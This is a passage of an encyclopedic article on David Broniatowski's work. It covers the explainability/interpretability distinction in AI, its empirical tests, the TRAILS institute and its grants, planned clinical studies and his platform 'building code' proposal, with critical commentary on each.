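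Broniatowski suggests that a program might achieve perfect precision by correctly classifying only a few cases. But the support vector machine's recall is 0.716, so it identifies most of the malicious accounts. Its perfect precision might still come from another error, such as test data leaking into the training data. The table is only an illustration, so these slips don't refute the theory, but they show that an expert's quick reading can be wrong and that readers need the exact numbers to find the error.

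### LIME, SHAP and Cynthia Rudin

Broniatowski used the distinction to criticize the popular tools of explainable AI. One of them, LIME, takes a single prediction by a complex model and fits a much simpler model that behaves similarly for nearby cases, to show which features mattered most. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a classifier had relied on the snow in the background when it mistook a husky for a wolf. Another tool, SHAP, gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction.

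He objects that these tools provide neither an explanation nor an interpretation. LIME describes a different model whose results only correlate with the original's, so it doesn't reveal how the original works. It can't show whether the wolf classifier would work on pictures without snow. SHAP doesn't indicate where its scores stop being valid, and an adversary can manipulate a system so that such tools produce misleading results. With both tools, a person still has to work out what the scores mean.

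This account of their limits is fair but understates their usefulness. From the snow example, a developer can see exactly what to investigate, and Broniatowski acknowledged early experiments in which people used LIME to remove misleading features and improve a classifier. He also cited evidence that showing people more of a model's workings doesn't necessarily help them. In one experiment, a transparent model with few features did not improve people's predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information to take in.

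Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already attacked such tools, arguing that a simple model of a complex one can mislead people about how the complex one works, and that developers should use a simple model in the first place when the stakes are high. Broniatowski agreed about the danger but defined the terms differently. For Rudin, an "interpretable" model is one whose form makes it useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject, for instance by never letting predicted risk fall as the dose rises. An "explainable" model is a second model built afterwards to account for a black box. A short list of rules that anyone can inspect is therefore interpretable in Rudin's sense. In Broniatowski's terms it is explainable, and it becomes interpretable only when a user can tell what its output means for a decision.

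Broniatowski's usage points to a real gap, because a doctor can follow every rule in a model and still not know how to treat the patient. But one of the cases in his report supports Rudin. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model of pneumonia patients that let users inspect the effect of each feature. It had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Broniatowski pointed out that finding this flaw might help a user debug the model or decide whether to trust it, without settling how to treat anyone. He was right, but a doctor who received only the interpretation "low risk" might have sent an asthmatic patient home.

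The same problem affects his proposal for "grey-box" models, which would give reasons for a decision in terms of the user's goals without describing every step. He modelled them on human experts, who can often justify a decision although they can't say exactly how they reached it. But the reasons an expert or a machine gives can be wrong.

### Adoption by NIST

NIST took up the distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. The framework cites Broniatowski's report and, much as he did, links explainability to how a system made a decision and interpretability to why. It nevertheless lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy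 AI, so an organization could follow it without assessing the two separately.

Broniatowski was the sixth of seven authors of another NIST report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Its principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs or processes, that its intended users should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system should operate only within its design limits and when it is sufficiently confident. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should indicate that it can't find a bird.

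Phillips and colleagues used "explanation" more broadly than Broniatowski did, for any evidence or reasoning about an output or a process. But they required explanations to be accurate, a requirement his account of interpretation lacks. They also recognized that accuracy can conflict with their requirement that users understand the explanation, since a full description may be useless to most people and a simple one may leave out something important.

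### The 2020 pilot

In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) examined whether users experience explainability and interpretability as different things. They ran the study at an event where four teams had built systems that assemble machine learning models automatically. The users included data scientists and specialists in subjects such as botany and counter-terrorism. Of the 86 people they recruited, 43 completed at least one test and rated the system they had used.

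The researchers reduced the survey to 39 measures and ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. It produced four groups: discovering new things, making sense of the output (interpretability), knowing how the system generated it (explainability), and using the charts. The correlation between interpretability and explainability was 0.33, so people who rated a system highly on one were only somewhat more likely to rate it highly on the other. People who scored higher on numeracy and cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer) found the output easier to interpret. No trait significantly predicted explainability.

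Gleaves and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. With barely more people than measures, a factor analysis can produce groups that would not appear in another sample. The explainability factor also accounted for only 5% of the variation in the answers.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the split. Several interpretability items were about what the user could do, such as "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying". Most explainability items were about what the system had done, such as whether it had let the user see how it made predictions. One item, on whether users could explain the reasoning behind the model's predictions, combined the two. It belongs under explainability by Broniatowski's definitions, but it was slightly more strongly associated with interpretability.

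### The 2024 gist experiment

The larger test, reported in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (2024), measured judgments as well as opinions. Gleaves and Broniatowski recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in the summer of 2021. The 205 people who remained after exclusions used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a link spreads on social media, to judge whether an article was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign.

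The tool gives three relevant figures: how many platforms the link spread to, the average number of tweets per user who shared it, and the share of tweets from the most active 10% of users. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates these figures. About half also received a second tutorial, "The Bottom Line", on what the figures mean. These users were told, for instance, that spreading to many platforms might indicate a campaign because it exposes more people to manipulation, and that most links have a score of 1 or lower.

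Each person then judged one of three links. All three led to false stories about COVID-19, but by the tool's figures one was clearly part of a campaign, one clearly was not, and one was ambiguous. The table shows the average ratings calculated from the Gleaves and Broniatowski regression, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree that the link was part of a campaign) to +3 (strongly agree).

| Link | First tutorial only | Both tutorials |
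|---|---|---|
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 |
| Ambiguous | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The gap between the clear cases roughly doubled, from 1.02 points to 2.02. The effect of the gist tutorial depended on the link (p = 0.03), but this interaction was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation left after allowing for the other effects (partial eta squared = 0.04). The tutorial did not significantly change the rating of any single link after correction for multiple comparisons.

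The tutorial also made people more suspicious of the ambiguous link, which they rated almost as highly as the clear campaign. Gleaves and Broniatowski see this as evidence for fuzzy-trace theory, because people would put both links in the category "possibly part of a campaign". A simpler explanation is that the ambiguous link had spread to the most platforms, and the tutorial had just told people that this was a warning sign. Nobody can say whether the participants' suspicion was right, because the links were classified using the tool's own figures rather than an independent investigation.

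A more basic problem is that the gist group received more information. The first tutorial explained how to calculate the figures but not how to use them to make a judgment. People who then learned what a high score suggests would probably do better under almost any theory. Gleaves and Broniatowski could not measure how long people spent reading, though they reasonably pointed out that fatigue can't explain the result, because the group with more to read did better. A fairer test would give both groups the same guidance, stated as a simple conclusion for one and in exact detail for the other.

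The design also limits how far the result generalizes. Each category contained only one link, so a peculiarity of one article, such as its subject, could have affected the ratings. Workers who reported more data science experience also tended to score lower on objective numeracy (correlation −0.56), which suggests that some exaggerated their skills. Gleaves and Broniatowski recommended repeating the work with professionals such as journalists, and Broniatowski has since planned a study with clinicians.

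The experiment weakened the case that users see explainability and interpretability as separate. Ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.74, even though the researchers had chosen the questions that measured each one most reliably in the pilot. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the pilot's 0.33, which describes statistical factors rather than average scores. The correlation may also be high because Information Tracer is a simple tool, and someone who knows how it counts platforms may easily understand what the count means. Even so, the larger sample gives little sign that ordinary users distinguish the two.

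The gist tutorial also did not significantly raise interpretability ratings (p = 0.11), so the experiment did not show that the tutorial worked by making the tool feel easier to interpret. People who found the tool interpretable distinguished better between the links, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

### Language models

Both studies concern systems from before ChatGPT. The pilot's users worked with conventional prediction models, and Information Tracer reports statistics about links. A chatbot makes gist much easier to provide because it can state a bottom line or supply details on request.

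*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared the gist and literal styles using an assistant built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by then. In the main study, 54 people chose between two options after uncovering facts about them one at a time, losing points for each fact. One group had no assistant. For the others, the assistant summarized their notes either as a gist or in literal detail.

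People chose more accurately with the assistant than without it, but overall the two styles did equally well. Gist had an advantage when the important facts came in random order, and it made people more confident in the information. It did not significantly help them stop searching at the right time, with 44.4% of the gist group's searches ending within the best range, compared with 41.7% for the other style. These comparisons are imprecise because each group had only about 18 people. The study also did not compare interpretation with explanation, since both the gist and the detailed summaries described the user's evidence rather than how the model worked.

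## The TRAILS institute and present work, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, GW Engineering reported that NIST had given Broniatowski a grant to study AI systems. A much larger award followed in May, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), funded with $20 million from NSF and NIST. The University of Maryland leads the institute, with GW, Morgan State University and Cornell as partners.

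Broniatowski helped start TRAILS. Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer scientist who directs it, was unsure whether to apply for the funding until Broniatowski proposed a joint bid with Morgan State, according to BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness*. They built the bid around participation, the idea that people affected by AI should help shape it.

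TRAILS describes four strands of research on its *Research* page. Katie Shilton of Maryland leads the work on involving the public in the design of AI, and Tom Goldstein, also of Maryland, leads the work on algorithms and metrics. Susan Ariel Aaronson of GW studies how governments can encourage participation and accountability. Broniatowski leads "sense-making", which covers how people understand AI systems and when they trust them. The federal grant description, reproduced in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, commits this strand to developing new measures of interpretability and explainability, so his distinction between the two became part of the institute's programme.

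The award runs from June 2023 to May 2028, and NSF had committed $17.2 million by September 2025. TRAILS passes on some of its money as seed grants, which let teams from several disciplines start a project and get first results before seeking outside funding. It made eight grants totaling $1.5 million in 2024, and The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper, reported five more totaling $685,000 in a second round. TRAILS (2025) announced a third round of seven grants totaling just over $750,000. In August 2026, TRAILS gave just over $515,000 to five projects, including ones on safer delivery drones and how local governments use AI. The four rounds total about $3.5 million, and the average grant fell from nearly $190,000 in the first round to just over $100,000 in the fourth.

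Broniatowski told the Hatchet, in *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, that the institute was moving from trying out new ideas to sustained support for those that had done well. That may be so, though seed grants would also shrink if a five-year award were running down. TRAILS was still active in March 2026, when it announced 11 smaller awards of up to $25,000 each for work with communities, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). More than 100 researchers were taking part by then, including people from all ten of GW's schools.

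### Who bears the harms, and how much trust is justified

When TRAILS launched, Broniatowski said in its *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) that AI can bring significant benefits but that many of its harms fall on "historically underrepresented" people, because the design process doesn't reflect their concerns. In his view, the people who design a system and label its training data may build in their own values and biases. Users who don't know this may take the output to be objective, and if they also can't tell what it means, they may not notice that the system reflects priorities they would reject.

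The institute aims for people's trust in a system to match how trustworthy the system is. By that standard, it is a mistake to distrust a good system as well as to trust a bad one.

Participation doesn't guarantee trust of this kind. Airline passengers have good reason to trust aircraft they had no part in designing, although Aaronson said at the launch that "there is no trust without participation". People may also trust a system more because someone consulted them, even if the consultation changed nothing. A better argument for participation is that the people affected know things the designers don't. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) describes an example that Michael Madaio, a researcher at Google, gave at the institute's 2026 conference. Someone checking an AI-generated picture of another country can confirm that a landmark belongs there but may miss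 clothing or customs that don't. Madaio and colleagues therefore held workshops in three South Asian countries, which produced five new ways to evaluate such images.

Broniatowski has mostly warned against trusting AI too much. In a video that TRAILS publicized in spring 2026 under the title *How Generative AI Works—and Why It Can Mislead Users*, he explained that systems such as ChatGPT learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, some of it false or harmful. People assume the system is intelligent because its output is fluent, but in his view it is only "generating text following patterns that make it sound like it's intelligent". He called for clearer risk assessment and accountability.

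He is right that a fluent answer can be false. But his description was out of date by 2026, when the best systems could work through problems that are hard for experts. A language model begins by learning patterns from text, but that doesn't determine what the finished system can do. Someone who took his description literally might trust a capable system too little.

Broniatowski and Lorien Abroms, his co-author on the Facebook study, tested how three chatbots answered people who wanted to stop smoking. In a 2025 headline on its *News* page, TRAILS reported that the chatbots gave sound advice "most of the time", so smokers still need a way to recognize unsound advice.

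### The antibiotic study

Broniatowski and Reyna have designed an experiment to find out what doctors understand about a model's predictions and how this affects their decisions. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a set of slides by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues posted in June 2025, describes the experiment, which uses the common emergency room decision of whether to give antibiotics to a patient with a cough or sore throat. The participants would be medical students, residents (doctors in training) and attendings (senior doctors).

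The models come from an earlier study of adults at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. Researchers used a nasal swab and a blood marker of inflammation to identify patients who probably had a viral infection, which antibiotics can't treat, and then built models to predict which patients these were. Broniatowski and colleagues would use two of them, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient to produce a probability, and a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of simple questions. Many computer scientists regard such models as inherently interpretable, and one purpose of the work is to check whether doctors get the gist of them.

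The study would randomly assign each participant to one of seven groups. Six groups would cover every pairing of the two models with three explanations: a verbatim one, a gist from a computer scientist's point of view, and a gist from a clinician's. The seventh, a control group, would see no model.

All participants would then judge the same eight invented patients in random order. One is a 39-year-old woman who has had a cough, sore throat and shaking chills for nine days, with a slight fever but no other known illness. The eight cases cover every combination of whether the clinical guideline, a physician's gist (general sense) of the case, and the model each favour withholding antibiotics. The researchers can see what participants do when, for instance, the model contradicts both the guideline and the physician's gist.

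Participants would rate how well they could interpret and explain the model and how far they agreed with statements of its gist. They would also take tests of numeracy and thinking style. Broniatowski and colleagues expect experienced doctors to rely on gist and be less swayed by the model. They expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong.

This design is much better than that of the 2024 experiment with Information Tracer because the participants have medical training and each judges eight cases. As in that experiment, though, the gist explanations may contain extra information, and it is unclear from the slides how the researchers would keep the content equal.

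The researchers' plan for using the doctors' decisions also has a problem, because they assume that people will agree with a model more often when they find it interpretable and explainable. A doctor who understands a model well should overrule it when it is wrong, as the researchers themselves expect experts to do, so agreement is a sign of understanding only when the model is right. The guideline could be the standard for judging whether the model is right, but in half of the eight cases it conflicts with the physician's gist, and in those cases the right answer is open to dispute.

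Broniatowski had written about this kind of difficulty in a 2017 paper with C. Tucker (its abstract is on TRAILS's *David Broniatowski* page). There he discussed construct validity, which is whether a set of metrics corresponds to what the researcher wants to measure. The slides do mention part of the problem, which is that a person's own rating can't reveal a misinterpretation.

The slides describe a plan. The team still had to finish the scenarios and the survey and then run a pilot, and it has apparently not published any results.

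### Trust after a failure

One of the August 2026 seed grants went to a project by Broniatowski and Reyna on why people respond differently to the same AI success or failure. They will use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, to study how people's values affect whom they hold responsible. They will also test whether explanations that fit a person's worldview rebuild trust better than technical detail does.

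The project follows from the role that fuzzy-trace theory gives to values. It also takes up the conflicting worldviews in debates about trustworthy AI, which *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026) had addressed in April.

But restoring trust is risky. If a company hasn't fixed its system, people are right to stay suspicious, but an explanation that suits their values might lead them to trust it anyway. By the institute's own standard, a successful explanation would raise trust only in systems that had improved. The study will be much more useful if it compares those systems with ones that have not.

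### Building codes and computing power

Broniatowski has also applied his argument about platform architecture to policy. In early 2026, he and Joseph Simons, a doctoral student at GW, published *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures* in Tech Policy Press. The article extends his earlier proposal for building codes to "large social and AI systems".

Broniatowski and Simons criticize two popular remedies. One is age limits, such as the Australian law that took full effect in December 2025. The other is a bill in Congress to end Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. They compare today's platforms to a casino with no windows and a floor plan that leads everyone past the gaming tables. An age limit keeps children out of the casino without giving them a community centre to go to instead. Ending Section 230 changes who is liable after a child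 comes to harm, but in their view it doesn't keep the child safe. That view underrates liability, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to redesign its product.

Under their code, platforms would publish how design choices, such as the rules for joining groups, would probably affect activity on them. Independent inspectors would receive standardized data on the network's structure, including how many alternative routes content can take. Companies would also have to show that their designs limit the harm from content that spreads very fast, whatever the content is. Engineers would write the standards, each government would decide whether to make them compulsory, and companies that complied would be protected from liability.

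Engineers understand why buildings burn or collapse much better than they understand platforms. Broniatowski's own studies of Facebook and Twitter could not separate the effect of architecture from that of public demand. If the standards were wrong, the liability protection would help companies without making anyone safer. The inspection data might provide the missing evidence, so it would make sense to collect it first and add the legal protection later.

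It is also unclear how the code would apply to AI. The measures concern groups, followers and the paths between users, and a chatbot on its own has none of these. A concern Broniatowski raised that March may be a better starting point. In UMIACS's *AI's Growing Energy Demands Raise Concerns About Infrastructure and Control* (2026), he said that only a handful of companies can afford the computing power to train and run advanced models, which gives them great influence over how AI develops. He also asked what would happen to a society that relied on AI for critical functions if a storm or grid failure cut off that power. Engineers already write standards for backup power in hospitals, and could do the same for AI services that people can't do without.

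### Posts and honours

Broniatowski is now a professor of engineering management and systems engineering at George Washington University, deputy director of TRAILS and its lead at GW, and a principal researcher at the university's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics. He was an associate professor when TRAILS launched in May 2023. GW had promoted him by November 2025, when GW Engineering's *Engineering and... News* (2025) called him a professor. Some of the university's web pages still give his old title.

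GW's engineering school named him its Outstanding Junior Researcher for 2019. By then he had published more than 30 journal articles and was leading a project for the National Institutes of Health on the problems social media data pose for public health officials and researchers. He has served on the National Academies' committee on understanding and addressing misinformation about science, as GW Engineering's newsletter reported in February 2025.
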